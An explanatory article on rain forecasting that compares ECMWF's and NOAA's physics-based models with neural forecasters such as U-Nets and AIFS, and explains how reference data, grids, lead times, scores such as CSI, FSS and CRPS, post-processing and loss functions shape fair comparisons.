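# Deep-learning and physics-based rain forecasts: where each is more reliable

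## How physics-based models and neural networks forecast rain

A rain forecast is an estimate of how much rain will fall on an area over a set period, such as the next hour or the day after tomorrow. For about seventy years, meteorologists have computed these estimates by numerical weather prediction, which uses physics-based models. These programs represent the atmosphere on a grid and solve the equations of motion, heat and moisture to calculate how it will change. Neural forecasters, a newer kind of program, replace those equations with a neural network, a large set of adjustable numbers that developers tune on decades of past weather until the network reproduces what happened next.

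Neural forecasters now match or beat physics-based models on many measures, and weather services run both. Choosing between them is harder for rain than for temperature or wind. The choice depends on the lead time (the time between the start of a forecast and the moment it describes), the threshold (the rain amount above which a user counts an event) and the region. This is largely because the two kinds of model produce rain in different ways.

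### From observations to rain in a physics-based model

A physics-based forecast starts from values of wind, temperature, humidity and pressure everywhere, including the many places without instruments. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) runs a global model called the Integrated Forecasting System (IFS). Its starting state combines measurements from satellites, weather stations and aircraft with a short forecast from the previous run, according to ECMWF's *From observations to forecasts* (2026). The method, four-dimensional variational assimilation (4D-Var), adjusts the state until its evolution over a 12-hour window fits both the earlier forecast and the measurements. Meteorologists call the result the analysis.

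The IFS then steps the analysis forward in time on a grid with points about 9 km apart (AlphaGalileo, *Forecast upgrade improves wind and temperature predictions*). For each grid box, the model holds the average wind, temperature and humidity, the share of the box under cloud, and the amounts of cloud water, cloud ice, rain and snow. In each time step, according to ECMWF's *IFS Documentation* (2026), the model first moves the air using the equations of fluid motion. It then runs routines for radiation, convection, cloud, turbulence and other processes, each starting from the values updated by the previous one.

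These routines are needed because much of the weather is smaller than a grid box. A thunderstorm's updraught, for example, may be only a kilometre or two across. A parametrization, or scheme, estimates the combined effect of such motions from the average conditions in the box. Two schemes produce the rain in the IFS.

The convection scheme handles showers and thunderstorms. It estimates, separately for each column of air, the mass of air that storms carry upward. For deep storms, ECMWF's developers assume that convection uses up the available energy (the energy a parcel of warm, moist air would gain by rising) over a given time, and the scheme calculates the mass from that assumption. For shallow convection, it calculates the mass from the energy budget of the air below cloud base. The cloud scheme covers rain from air that rises over whole grid boxes, as along a warm front. It has separate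 equations for cloud water, cloud ice, rain and snow, and computes gains and losses from condensation, evaporation, collision, melting and freezing.

Convection schemes date from the 1960s, when global models had grid spacings of around 400 km. Bechtold (2008), in *Convection Parametrization*, writes that they are used partly to keep models numerically stable. Without a scheme, whole grid boxes of air could saturate and rise at once, which could make the computation break down.

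Real showers drift with the wind, but rain from the IFS convection scheme used to fall in the model column that produced it, so the model's showers tended to stay in place and seldom travelled inland from the sea. Cycle 50r1, the IFS version that ECMWF put into service on 12 May 2026, passes much of the convective rain to the cloud scheme, where wind can carry it and dry air can evaporate it. In *Upgrade to IFS Cycle 50r1*, Polichtchouk, Massart and Kipling report that root-mean-square error for rain fell by 1–2%, but the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which measures the error of a whole probability forecast, got worse by up to 3%. Half of that loss disappears when the verification accounts for uncertainty in the observations. They attribute the rest to the model producing about 1% more rain in total, with a slight shift toward light rain. Comparisons that used earlier IFS forecasts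 tested the older treatment of showers.

The High-Resolution Rapid Refresh (HRRR), a model of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), has grid points 3 km apart. This spacing is fine enough for the equations of motion to produce thunderstorms without a separate scheme for deep convection, so meteorologists call the HRRR a convection-allowing model. Its storms move, merge and reach heavy rain rates, though a 3 km grid represents individual updraughts only coarsely. The finer grid also takes more computing time. The HRRR covers only the contiguous United States and Alaska, and its longest forecasts reach 48 hours, according to NOAA's *HRRR*.

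A physics-based model's rain forecast is also unreliable in the first hours. The analysis it starts from captures broad fields of wind and moisture better than it captures the updraughts and falling rain of storms already under way, so the model has to build those storms up. Meteorologists call this spin-up. NOAA shortens it in the HRRR by feeding in radar data every 15 minutes over a one-hour period, as WIFIRE's *High-Resolution Rapid Refresh (HRRR)* describes. Spin-up is much of the reason neural networks can do better in forecasts for the next few hours, because a network that starts from a radar image begins with the rain already in place.

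Small errors in the starting state grow with lead time, and a single forecast doesn't show how large they have become. ECMWF therefore also runs an ensemble of 51 forecasts for the same period. One is a control, and the other 50 have slightly altered starting states and random changes to the model's physics schemes. If 15 of those 50 predict more than 20 mm of rain at some place, the raw probability of more than 20 mm there is 30%.

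### How a U-Net turns maps into maps

A U-Net is a neural network that takes in one or more maps and produces another map of similar size. Its inventors designed it in 2015 to label cells in microscope images. Meteorologists adopted it because they too want a value at every point of a map. Chase, Harrison and colleagues (2022) explain its parts to working forecasters in *A Machine Learning Tutorial for Operational Meteorology, Part II*.

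The input is a stack of maps on one grid, for instance the last few radar images, or one map each of humidity, wind and temperature. Layers called convolutions process the stack. A convolution slides a small window, often 3 by 3 pixels, across a map and replaces each pixel with a weighted sum of the pixels under the window:

new value at (x, y) = σ( Σ w(i, j) · p(x+i, y+j) + b )

Here p stands for the old pixel values, w for the weights, b for a constant and σ for a simple non-linear function. Each set of weights is a filter. Training sets the weights, and one filter may come to respond to the sharp edge of a line of storms while another responds to broad areas of moist air.

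Between convolutions, the network shrinks the maps by downsampling, or pooling, which keeps only the average or largest value in each 2-by-2 block of pixels and so halves the width and height. The number of filters typically doubles at each level, which partly makes up for the lost pixels. Chase and colleagues used maps of 48 by 48 pixels, each pixel about 8 km across. Three rounds of pooling would reduce such a map to 6 by 6 pixels, each about 64 km across. A filter three pixels wide would then span nearly 200 km, enough to relate a storm to the front that drives it.

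At the lowest level, the bottleneck, the network holds a coarse summary of the scene in many layers, and from there it works back up. Upsampling doubles the width and height, for example by copying each pixel into a 2-by-2 block, and a convolution refines the result. These steps alone would give a blurred map, because pooling discards exact positions. So at each level a skip connection copies the map of the same size from the way down and stacks it beside the upsampled one, and the next convolution uses both. The steps repeat until the map is back at its original size and each pixel holds the output, such as millimetres of rain or the probability of passing a threshold.

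Skip connections can pass on only the detail that the input contains. They help a U-Net keep the outline of a current storm, or place rain on a mountain ridge if the input includes terrain. But no input map contains a storm's exact position three hours from now, so the forecast of that position can still be blurry.

How the network behaves depends heavily on its loss function, the measure of error that training reduces. The training program runs a batch of past cases through the network and computes the loss L. It works out how L would change with each weight θ, then moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers L:

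θ(new) = θ(old) − η · ∂L/∂θ

The step size η is the learning rate, and the program repeats the procedure over many passes through the data. Developers commonly train on the mean squared error or the mean absolute error to predict rain amounts. To predict whether rain passes a threshold, they use cross-entropy, which penalises confident wrong probabilities most. Some researchers train on the fractions skill score, which compares the rainy fraction of each neighbourhood in the forecast and in the observations. Training on squared error lowers the peaks of heavy rain because it pushes forecasts towards an average over the possible outcomes.

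### The three jobs of a U-Net in rain forecasting

A U-Net can be trained to predict a radar or satellite image some minutes or hours ahead from the last hour or so of images. This forecast is called a nowcast. The applications that Chase and colleagues list include short-term forecasts of this kind for lightning and convection. The network needs no analysis and has no spin-up. But its input covers only a limited area and only what the instrument measures, so it contains little information about storms that have yet to form or are still outside the map.

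A U-Net can also produce a rain map from maps of humidity, wind, temperature and pressure at the same moment. In effect, the network replaces the convection and cloud schemes, while another model forecasts the input maps. Any error in that model's winds or moisture passes into the rain map. Translating satellite images into radar maps, which Chase and colleagues also list, is a similar task.

Neural networks can also correct a physics-based forecast. The network takes the physics-based model's rain forecast as input, usually with other fields, and learns to predict the rain that instruments observed. Downscaling, which adds fine detail to coarse model output, is a related use. A U-Net can learn to correct recurring errors, such as too much drizzle or too little rain on windward slopes. It has much less information for correcting a one-off error, such as a forecast that places today's storm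 50 km too far west.

The meaning of a comparison between a U-Net and a physics-based model depends on what the U-Net does. If a U-Net that corrects the physics-based model's forecasts scores better than that model, the result shows that the correction improves the forecasts, not that a neural network can replace the physics. A nowcasting U-Net that scores better over two hours has outperformed the physics-based model without its help, but in the period when spin-up reduces that model's accuracy most.

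### Global AI models

GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and ECMWF's Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS) are global AI models, neural networks that forecast the state of the whole atmosphere step by step. Most such models are not U-Nets. *AIFS Single 1.1.0* (Moldovan, Pinnington and colleagues, 2026) describes the design of AIFS. A graph neural network, which passes information along links between neighbouring points, transfers values from a grid of about 0.25 degrees to a coarser one of 40,320 points, about 1 degree apart. Sixteen layers of a transformer, the type of network behind large language models, then process the coarse grid, and a second graph network returns the result to the fine one. AIFS uses the state of the atmosphere six hours ago and now to predict the state six hours ahead, then uses its own output as input for the next step. A ten-day forecast takes about two and a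 half minutes on one graphics processor.

Evidence about these models still applies to U-Nets on some questions. Developers train many of them on the same data, often with the same squared-error loss. Moldovan and colleagues note that GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi all forecast overly smooth rain and too many weak events despite large differences in architecture, which suggests that the shared loss and data are the cause. A finding that GraphCast smooths heavy rain is therefore a reason to expect the same of a U-Net trained with squared error, but it isn't evidence about whether the U-Net's pooling and skip connections help or hurt.

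Global AI models also treat rain differently from the IFS. In a physics-based model, rain removes water from the air, and the heat from condensation changes the winds, which affect the rain in the next step. In the current AIFS ensemble, rain is an output and never an input, according to ECMWF, so errors in the rain map do not feed into the next step. However, nothing forces the rain to balance the moisture that the forecast air loses.

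### Why rain is hard for both

Rain can go from nothing to a downpour within five kilometres, while temperature varies smoothly over tens of kilometres. A model's grid box holds only an average. If a storm drops 100 mm on an area 10 km square and the rest of a 31 km box stays dry, the box average is about 10 mm. A model with that grid could forecast the average exactly and still predict far less rain than a gauge under the storm would measure.

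Most places are dry most of the time, but a network with unrestricted output has trouble predicting exactly zero rain. An earlier version of AIFS produced negative rain in some places and false drizzle in many others. Moldovan and colleagues added a final step, used during training as well, that sets every negative value to zero. The network could then represent dry conditions with any negative value and rain amounts with positive values. This improved rain scores by up to 12%, more than any of their other changes did.

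Rain amounts are heavy-tailed, meaning that a few extreme events are far larger than the rest. These events cause floods, and a neural network's training data includes few of them for any one place. Physics-based models do not learn from examples in this way, but their schemes also contain approximations, and developers have few extreme cases to check them against.

Most global AI models learn from ERA5, ECMWF's reanalysis, which reconstructs past weather by blending observations with a physics-based model. Observations keep ERA5's temperature and pressure close to reality, but its rain comes largely from the schemes in the IFS. ERA5 uses IFS cycle 41r2, which dates from 2016, on a 31 km grid. A network that reproduces ERA5 rain perfectly has therefore learned to imitate the 2016 convection scheme, including its showers that stay in place.

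ERA5's successor, ERA6, will be a better record, with a 14 km grid. The first release, covering 2007 onwards, is due towards the end of 2027, according to ECMWF's *ERA6 reanalysis is in production* (2026). But ERA6 runs on cycle 49r2 of ECMWF's forecasting model, which predates the new treatment of convective rain in cycle 50r1.

### The systems in operation

On 12 May 2026, ECMWF upgraded its physics-based system, IFS, to cycle 50r1 and its AI system, AIFS, to version 2. AIFS Single makes one forecast, while AIFS ENS makes an ensemble by adding random noise inside the network so that each run gives a different plausible outcome. ECMWF trained the first version of AIFS ENS on a form of CRPS, and Clare, Hahner and colleagues report in *Implementation of AIFS v2* that version 2 uses a new multi-scale loss. Findings about models trained on squared error therefore may not hold for AIFS ENS. Version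 2 of AIFS ENS also adopts the limits on rain that AIFS Single already had, which reduce spurious small amounts.

| System | Kind | Grid | Longest forecast | Source of its rain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFS cycle 50r1 | physics-based, global | about 9 km | 15 days | convection and cloud schemes |
| AIFS ENS version 2 | global AI model | about 31 km | 15 days | network output, after training on ERA5 and IFS data |
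| HRRR | physics-based, regional | 3 km | 48 hours | simulated storms |
| RRFS | physics-based, regional | 3 km | 84 hours | simulated storms |

AIFS still depends on the physics-based system because it starts from the IFS analysis, and ECMWF did not train AIFS ENS version 2 directly on observations. Clare and colleagues found that starting the old AIFS from the new 50r1 analysis raised near-surface temperature errors by up to 20%. They had to train it further on trial data from 50r1 to remove most of the damage. ECMWF is testing neural-network forecasts made directly from observations, without an analysis, and began introducing them in real time in November 2026.

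The newest system in the United States is the Rapid Refresh Forecast System (RRFS), which NOAA put into service on 3 November 2026. It covers all of North America on a 3 km grid. The National Weather Service's *Service Change Notice 26-48* (2026) specifies lead times of 84 hours for the four main runs each day and 18 hours for the others, although NOAA's press release mentions seven days. Five additional ensemble members, with altered starting states and physics, run to 60 hours. The ensemble products combine the current run with the one from six hours earlier and, over the contiguous United States and Alaska, add two HRRR forecasts for a total of 14 members. The HRRR, which NOAA last upgraded in December 2020, continues to run alongside the RRFS.

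Forecasting models change quickly, so a study's results may not apply to the versions now in use. On the day of the May upgrade, ECMWF stopped running GraphCast, Pangu-Weather, FourCastNet and Aurora, the outside AI models that feature in much of the published literature. ECMWF (2026) had tentatively planned to launch version 3 of both forms of AIFS in the last quarter of the year, but had not announced a launch by 4 December.

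## Choosing the observations and scores for a fair comparison

How far to trust a comparison of rain forecasts depends on which record of rain is treated as the truth, which grid and hours are used, and which score is chosen. These choices can reverse a ranking. In *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?*, Biegert, Zhang and colleagues (2026) applied different scores to the same forecasts of record heat, cold and wind. ECMWF's physics-based model ranked best on one score and, at longer lead times, worst on another.

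### Which record of rain to treat as the truth

Only rain gauges measure rain directly, but they record local peaks that a grid-box average leaves out. Even a perfect forecast of box averages therefore looks too dry compared with gauge readings on the wettest days. Stations are also sparse in much of the tropics and missing over most of the ocean. In gridded gauge data, changes in the set of reporting stations produced false trends and a sudden rise in extremes around the mid-1970s, according to *Decision-oriented benchmarking to transform AI weather forecast access* (2026).

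Gauge data also need cleaning. *Evaluating Extreme Precipitation Forecasts* (Loveday and Hertneky, 2025) compared GraphCast with the HRRR at US weather stations. It excluded one-minute totals above 38 mm and six-hour totals above 840 mm, the world records, and gave less weight to stations in dense clusters. A referee of the paper pointed to SEEPS4ALL and WeatherReal, two ready-made sets of station data for such tests.

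Radar fills the gaps between gauges. It estimates rainfall from the echo off raindrops, so its totals are wrong when the drops are unusually large or small. Mountains block the beam, and far from the radar it passes above low clouds. Maps that combine radar with gauges, such as the US products MRMS and Stage IV, correct some of these errors. *Improving global precipitation forecasts with an AI weather model* (Schmitt, Delorme and colleagues, 2026) describes such maps as the closest to the truth, but much of the tropics has none.

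IMERG covers nearly the whole globe every half hour by combining microwave measurements from polar-orbiting satellites with infrared images from geostationary ones. NASA issues Early, Late and Final versions, and the Final version adjusts the totals to match gauges. Walz, Knippertz and colleagues (2024) point out in *Physics-based vs. data-driven 24-hour probabilistic forecasts of precipitation* that the size of that adjustment depends on how many gauges a region has. IMERG is therefore weakest as an independent check where gauges are few. Its coverage is also less complete poleward of 70°. Still, Schmitt and colleagues note that it consistently ranks first among global satellite products in tests against radar and gauges.

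ERA5 has no gaps, but its rain comes from a model and has known errors, which Schmitt and colleagues list. In the tropics it produces rain about twice as often as satellite products show, and at the wrong time of day. It underestimates rain from large organised storm clusters, which bring over half of all tropical rain, by 25–34%. Across the islands between Asia and Australia, its heaviest 1% of rain amounts are less than half of IMERG's. ERA5 does better outside the tropics, and *An evaluation of ERA5 precipitation for climate monitoring* (2022) recommends it mainly for those regions. Even there it has faults, including a dry bias in the United States.

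A reference dataset is most misleading when one of the models being compared was trained on it. Suppose ERA5 shows 2 mm of drizzle on a day when the gauges stay dry. If forecasts are scored against ERA5, a network that has learned ERA5's biases and forecasts 2 mm has an error of zero, while a physics-based model that correctly forecasts a dry day has an error of 2 mm.

Networks trained on IMERG have the same problem. Kalita, Vilallonga and Atchade (2024), in *Data-driven rainfall prediction at a regional scale*, trained a U-Net for Ghana on IMERG and then scored it against IMERG, alongside an ECMWF ensemble that had not been fitted to IMERG. Schmitt and colleagues retrained AIFS with IMERG rain in place of ERA5 rain, leaving the architecture and loss unchanged, and the CRPS against IMERG fell by 19% at one day. Some of that gain probably comes from better rain forecasts and some from closer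 imitation of IMERG. A test against IMERG can't separate the two, but a test against a third dataset can. *Do Climate Models Need Microphysical and Convective Parameterizations* (2026) includes such a test, of an IMERG-trained network against Stage IV over the eastern United States.

The starting state can favour a network as well. ERA5 blends observations over a 12-hour window, so its state at a given hour reflects measurements from later hours. A network that starts from ERA5 therefore has information that no forecaster had at the time. Schmitt and colleagues started their test forecasts at 06 and 18 UTC for this reason. ERA5 also comes out about five days late, so nobody could run such a forecast in real time.

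These effects matter even for temperature, which is much easier to measure than rain. In *Probabilistic measures afford fair comparisons of AIWP and NWP model output*, Gneiting, Biegert and colleagues (2025) scored the same forecasts against ERA5 and against the IFS analysis. For temperature near the ground, the models' ranking depended on which they used.

### Matching the grid, the hours and the cases

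Averaging rain over larger boxes lowers the peaks, so a fair comparison puts both forecasts and the observations on the same grid. Conservative regridding averages all the fine cells, weighted by area, which preserves the total rain. Walz and colleagues used it in their African study to bring IMERG and the ECMWF forecasts to 1 degree. Interpolation instead estimates each new value from a few nearby points, so a narrow downpour may survive or vanish depending on where the points fall. The comparison in *GraphCast Skill and Systematic Biases in Indian Summer Monsoon Forecasts* (2026) used IMERG data interpolated from 0.1 to 0.25 degrees.

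Regridding forecasts to a common coarse grid removes the fine detail that a convection-allowing model is designed to provide. Loveday and Hertneky avoided regridding by comparing equal areas. One GraphCast cell over the United States covers about 21 by 27 km, the same area as 7 by 9 HRRR points. They treated the 63 HRRR values as a small ensemble for the station at the centre, and did the same for larger areas.

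Authors also count lead time differently. The "18-hour" forecast of Kalita and colleagues uses data from 12 UTC to predict rain over the 24 hours starting at 06 UTC the next day, so the forecast period ends 42 hours after the data. They compared it with ECMWF's 12 UTC run over the same 24 hours, which is a fair comparison. Their "12-hour" U-Net predicts the same 24 hours from data taken at 18 UTC, so it has six hours of newer information than the ECMWF run it is compared with. A safer measure of lead time is the time from the newest input to the end of the rain period.

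The number of independent cases matters more than the number of grid cells. Kalita and colleagues tested on 55 days, which gives 225,280 cell values. Their significance test treats each value as independent, but neighbouring cells tend to get rain together, so the evidence is much closer to 55 cases. Gneiting and colleagues accounted for dependence by grouping successive forecasts into blocks. They randomly flipped the sign of the score difference for whole blocks, repeated this 1,000 times, and checked how often chance alone produced a difference as large as the real one.

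The test period must also come after the training data. Loveday and Hertneky began theirs in 2022 because GraphCast had been fine-tuned on data through 2021.

### Counting hits, misses and false alarms

For a chosen threshold, such as 10 mm in 24 hours, each cell on each day falls into one of four groups. A hit (H) is an event that the model forecast and that happened. A miss (M) happened without a forecast, and a false alarm (F) was forecast but did not happen. The rest are correct forecasts of no event. With N cells in total, the standard scores are:

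- precision = H / (H + F)
- recall, or probability of detection = H / (H + M)
- critical success index, CSI = H / (H + M + F)
- equitable threat score, ETS = (H − R) / (H + M + F − R), where R = (H + M)(H + F) / N
- frequency bias = (H + F) / (H + M)

R is the number of hits that chance alone would give. If 50 of 1,000 cells had heavy rain, and a model forecast heavy rain in 40 cells and was right in 20, then H is 20, M is 30 and F is 20. Precision is 0.50, recall 0.40, CSI 0.29 and frequency bias 0.80. Chance would give 2 hits, so the ETS is 18/68, or 0.26.

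Frequency bias equals recall divided by precision, so a reader can work it out when a paper gives only those two scores. This is useful because a model can raise its recall simply by forecasting more rain, and a forecast of heavy rain everywhere has a recall of 1. Testing only on days with heavy rain also hides false alarms, a problem that statisticians call the forecaster's dilemma.

Scoring an ensemble's warnings also requires choosing how many members must pass the rain threshold. Schmitt and colleagues counted a warning when at least 15 of 50 members did. A lower cut-off would have raised both recall and false alarms. The order of averaging also matters. Kalita and colleagues computed precision separately in each of 4,096 cells and then averaged the results. With 55 days and a threshold that about one cell in ten passes, each cell has only five or six heavy-rain days on average, and precision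 is undefined in cells where the model never forecasts heavy rain. Adding up the counts across cells before computing precision gives a steadier figure.

### The double penalty

All these scores compare forecast and observed rain in the same cell, which works badly for storms. Suppose a storm drops 20 mm on each of four cells in a row, and the model forecasts a storm of the right size and strength four cells too far east. There are no hits, four misses and four false alarms, so the CSI is 0. The squared error is 400 in each of eight cells, or 3,200 in total. A forecast of no rain would be wrong in only four cells, for a total of 1,600. This is called the double penalty, because the misplaced storm is penalized both where rain fell and where it was forecast.

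A blurred forecast does better still:

| Forecast | Summed squared error | CSI at 5 mm | CSI at 15 mm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 mm storm, four cells away | 3,200 | 0 | 0 |
| no rain | 1,600 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 mm over all eight cells | 800 | 0.5 | 0 |

Antonio (2026) states this in a general form in *Investigating How the Fractions Skill Score and Brier Divergence Skill Score*. If r is the correlation between forecast and observations, the forecast with the lowest squared error has r times the observed variability. At a correlation of 0.6, that forecast has only 60% of the real contrast between wet and dry places. Seegebrecht, Wahl and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging scale dependent accuracy measures for a fair comparison*, are testing a method to distinguish models with more information from models that score better by leaving out detail. It splits squared error at each spatial scale into information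 error and noise error.

### The fractions skill score

The fractions skill score (FSS) gives credit for near misses. Each cell becomes 1 if its rain passes the threshold and 0 if not. A square window then moves across both maps, and at each position the score uses the fraction of the window that passes, f in the forecast and o in the observations:

FSS = 1 − Σ(f − o)² / (Σf² + Σo²)

The denominator is a sum of squares equal to the largest value the numerator could reach, which occurs when the forecast and observed rain never overlap. A perfect forecast scores 1 and a complete mismatch scores 0. To score many forecasts together, Antonio and Aitchison (2023), in *How to derive skill from the Fractions Skill Score*, recommend adding up the numerators and denominators separately before dividing, because the score is undefined for a day that is dry in both maps.

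For the misplaced storm, a window of one cell gives an FSS of 0, like the CSI. With a window three cells wide, the observed fractions along the row are 1/3, 2/3, 1, 1, 2/3 and 1/3. The forecast has the same six values, shifted four cells east, so the two sets overlap in two cells. The numerator is 48/9, the denominator is 56/9, and the FSS is 0.14. It keeps rising as the window widens:

| Window width (cells) | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 9 | 15 |
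|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FSS | 0 | 0.14 | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.65 | 0.80 |

At a 15 mm threshold, the dry forecast and the blurred one both score 0 at every width. The FSS therefore distinguishes a misplaced storm from a missing one, as long as the blurred rain stays below the threshold.

Many papers call a forecast useful once its FSS passes (1 + p)/2, where p is the observed share of cells above the threshold. For rare events this cutoff is about 0.5, which the misplaced storm reaches at a window of seven cells. Antonio and Aitchison show that the cutoff has no clear meaning as a test of skill, because its derivation uses one forecast in the numerator and another in the denominator. They propose comparing with a forecast that scatters the right number of wet cells at random. If 1% of cells are wet, that random forecast scores 0.01 at a window of one cell, while the usual cutoff is 0.505,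 so a forecast can be far better than random and still fail the usual test. The cutoff is still a rough guide to how far the forecast rain is displaced, since for a narrow band of rain the FSS reaches 0.5 when the window is twice as wide as the displacement.

Antonio writes the FSS in terms of the ratio of forecast to observed frequency and finds that the score is often highest when that ratio is above 1, which favours forecasts with too many events. For example, if the fractions vary by twice their mean and correlate at 0.5 with the observed ones, a forecast with the right frequency scores 0.60, and one with 60% too many events scores 0.62. Antonio therefore advises percentile thresholds, which compare, for instance, the wettest 5% of forecast cells with the wettest 5% of observed cells. This removes the frequency error from the score, so a paper has to report that error separately.

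Larger excesses of forecast rain lower the FSS. *Cumulus parameterization controls simulated rainfall more than microphysics* (2026) compares two convection schemes over the Western Himalaya at 35 mm a day. The scheme that produced too much heavy rain had the higher recall, 0.68 against 0.53, but the other had the better FSS for windows of three points or more. *A Generative Deep Learning Approach to Stochastic Downscaling of Precipitation Forecasts* (2022) reports that random speckle can raise the FSS at intermediate window widths. The researchers found no such flaw when they replaced the 0s and 1s, which mark whether each point exceeds the threshold, with the share of ensemble members above it.

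### Scoring a probability forecast

If F(x) is the forecast probability of x mm or less, and y is the rain that fell, then the formula for the CRPS is

CRPS = ∫ (F(x) − 1{y ≤ x})² dx

where 1{y ≤ x} is 1 once x reaches y and 0 before. For an ensemble, this equals the average distance of the members from y, minus half the average distance between pairs of members. Suppose four members forecast 0, 0, 10 and 20 mm and the day stays dry. The average distance from zero is 7.5 mm, half the average distance between pairs is 4.4 mm, and the CRPS is 3.1 mm. A single forecast of the mean, 7.5 mm, has no spread to subtract, so its CRPS is its absolute error, 7.5 mm. The standard formula also puts small ensembles at a disadvantage. A "fair" version corrects for this by dividing the sum over pairs by M(M − 1) instead of M², where M is the number of members.

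The CRPS adds up the errors in the forecast probabilities over all thresholds. Most days bring little or no rain, so low thresholds dominate the total, as Loveday and Hertneky found. A better CRPS is therefore weak evidence that a model forecasts 50 mm days better.

### Turning one forecast into probabilities

The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) favours ensembles over single forecasts. Developers can also train a network to minimise the score a benchmark uses, such as squared error, giving the network an advantage over physics-based models, which are not trained this way. Gneiting and colleagues address both problems by converting every single-valued forecast into probabilities and then computing the CRPS.

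*Easy Uncertainty Quantification (EasyUQ)* (Walz, Henzi and colleagues, 2022) introduced a method that turns a forecast amount into a probability distribution, using only past forecasts and the rain that followed. It assumes that a higher forecast never means a lower chance of heavy rain. For example, if six past days had forecasts of 1, 3, 6, 9, 14 and 22 mm, and more than 10 mm fell on the third, fifth and sixth, the outcomes are 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 1, where 1 means more than 10 mm fell. The third and fourth outcomes are out of order, so isotonic regression replaces both with their average, giving 0, 0, ½, ½, 1, 1. A new forecast of 8 mm therefore gets a 50% chance of more than 10 mm. Repeating this for every rain amount in the record gives the full distribution.

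Only the order of the forecasts affects EasyUQ's probabilities. If a network halves every amount, the probabilities stay the same, because the method learns that the network's "10 mm" means 20 mm. In a simulation by Gneiting and colleagues, four versions of one forecast had root-mean-square errors from 7.6 to 12.5, yet after EasyUQ all four had the same CRPS, 3.52. Any differences that remain between forecasts after EasyUQ reflect discrimination, the ability to tell wetter days from drier ones. EasyUQ can't give any probability to an amount larger than the record contains, and it needs hundreds of cases.

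A comparison is fair only if both sides get this correction. Walz, Henzi and colleagues applied EasyUQ to ECMWF's single high-resolution run for rain at Frankfurt airport, using forecasts from 2007 to 2014, and tested it on 2015 and 2016. At one day, the corrected single run had a CRPS of 0.73 mm, against 0.75 mm for ECMWF's full 51-member ensemble. It also scored better at two days, but the ensemble scored better from the third day on. The single run did better at first because it had been corrected, not because it contained more information. The ensemble's values were uncorrected grid-box averages scored against one gauge. A corrected network that scores better than the raw ensemble may therefore owe its advantage to the correction, so the result doesn't show that the network forecasts rain better.

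In the Ghana study, Kalita and colleagues applied EasyUQ to their U-Net but left the ECMWF ensemble uncorrected, because they had no ECMWF forecasts for the training period. The 18-hour U-Net led by about 3% in mean absolute error and 31% in CRPS, and correcting only the U-Net may explain much of the gap. For the wider region of northern tropical Africa, Walz, Knippertz and colleagues applied EasyUQ to both their U-Net and ECMWF's single run, and also included a corrected ensemble.

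Researchers can fit the correction on earlier years, which tests a forecast that someone could have issued at the time. Gneiting and colleagues instead fit it to each model on the test period and call the resulting score the potential CRPS. This gives each model the best correction the data allow and requires no archive of old forecasts. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) uses the same approach for extremes. The potential CRPS can be slightly optimistic, and it doesn't measure whether the rainfall amounts on the map are right, which users care about. People who read the raw forecast therefore need the uncorrected scores as well.

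### Checking a published comparison

Biegert and colleagues list the choices that differ between studies, from the observations to the definition of an extreme. For rain, these are the points to check:

| Check | Reason for doubt |
|---|---|
| Reference data | One model trained on them, or they come from one model's own analysis |
| Test period | It overlaps the training or fine-tuning years, or covers only a few weeks |
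| Starting state | The network starts from ERA5 and the physics-based model from a live analysis |
| Grid | The authors interpolated the rain, or scored a 3 km model cell by cell |
| Lead time | One model's newest data are hours more recent than the other's |
| Threshold | The paper omits the accumulation period or the number of observed events |
| Yes-or-no scores | Recall or CSI appears without frequency bias |
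| FSS | The paper omits the window width in kilometres, or uses fixed thresholds without reporting bias |
| Loss function | The headline score is the one the network trained on |
| Correction | Only one side has had statistical post-processing |
| Kind of forecast | A single run competes with an ensemble or an ensemble mean |
| Model version | The weather service has since replaced it |

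## Checking a network for smoothed rain

A neural forecaster can have the lowest squared error in a comparison while its maps show almost no heavy rain. This smoothing comes mainly from the training objective, so it appears in networks of very different design. Four tests reveal it, though a coarse grid can produce similar test results.

### Why the training aim lowers the peaks

Suppose that on a certain kind of day a place has a 30% chance of 40 mm of rain and otherwise stays dry, and that nothing in the available data narrows this down. A network trained on squared error will settle on the forecast x that minimises

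0.3 · (40 − x)² + 0.7 · x²

Suppose that on days with a certain weather pattern there is a 30% chance of 40 mm of rain and a 70% chance of none. A network trained to minimize squared error forecasts 12 mm on every such day, the mean of the possible outcomes. For a network trained to minimize absolute error, the expected error of a forecast of x mm is 0.3 · (40 − x) + 0.7 · x, or 12 + 0.4x. This is smallest at x = 0, the median, so that network always forecasts no rain. Neither network ever forecasts 20 mm, although 40 mm falls on three such days in ten.

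Biegert and colleagues note that a single run of a physics-based model is one possible course of the weather, not a mean or a median. If the model has the odds right, it forecasts 40 mm on 30% of the days when there is a 30% chance of that much rain. Its wet days match the real ones only by chance, so 100 such days produce an average of 9 hits, 21 misses and 21 false alarms.

| Forecast | Mean squared error (mm²) | Mean absolute error (mm) | Frequency bias at 20 mm | CSI at 20 mm |
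|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 mm every day (mean) | 336 | 16.8 | 0 | 0 |
| dry every day (median) | 480 | 12.0 | 0 | 0 |
| 40 mm on a random 30% of days | 672 | 16.8 | 1 | 0.18 |

The physics-based forecast has twice the squared error of the 12 mm forecast, but it is the only one of the three with the right number of heavy-rain days. None of the three distinguishes wet days from dry ones. The 12 mm forecast also predicts lighter rain too often, with a frequency bias of 3.3 at a threshold of 10 mm.

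For any distribution of outcomes, the mean gives the lowest expected squared error and the median the lowest expected absolute error, as Gneiting explains in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (2009). The mean and median are far apart for skewed quantities such as rain. Gneiting simulated a volatile asset price, which is also skewed, and compared a forecaster who knew the true mean with one who always forecast a value near zero (0.05). The second had a higher squared error (7.61 against 5.07) but a slightly lower absolute error (0.96 against 0.97).

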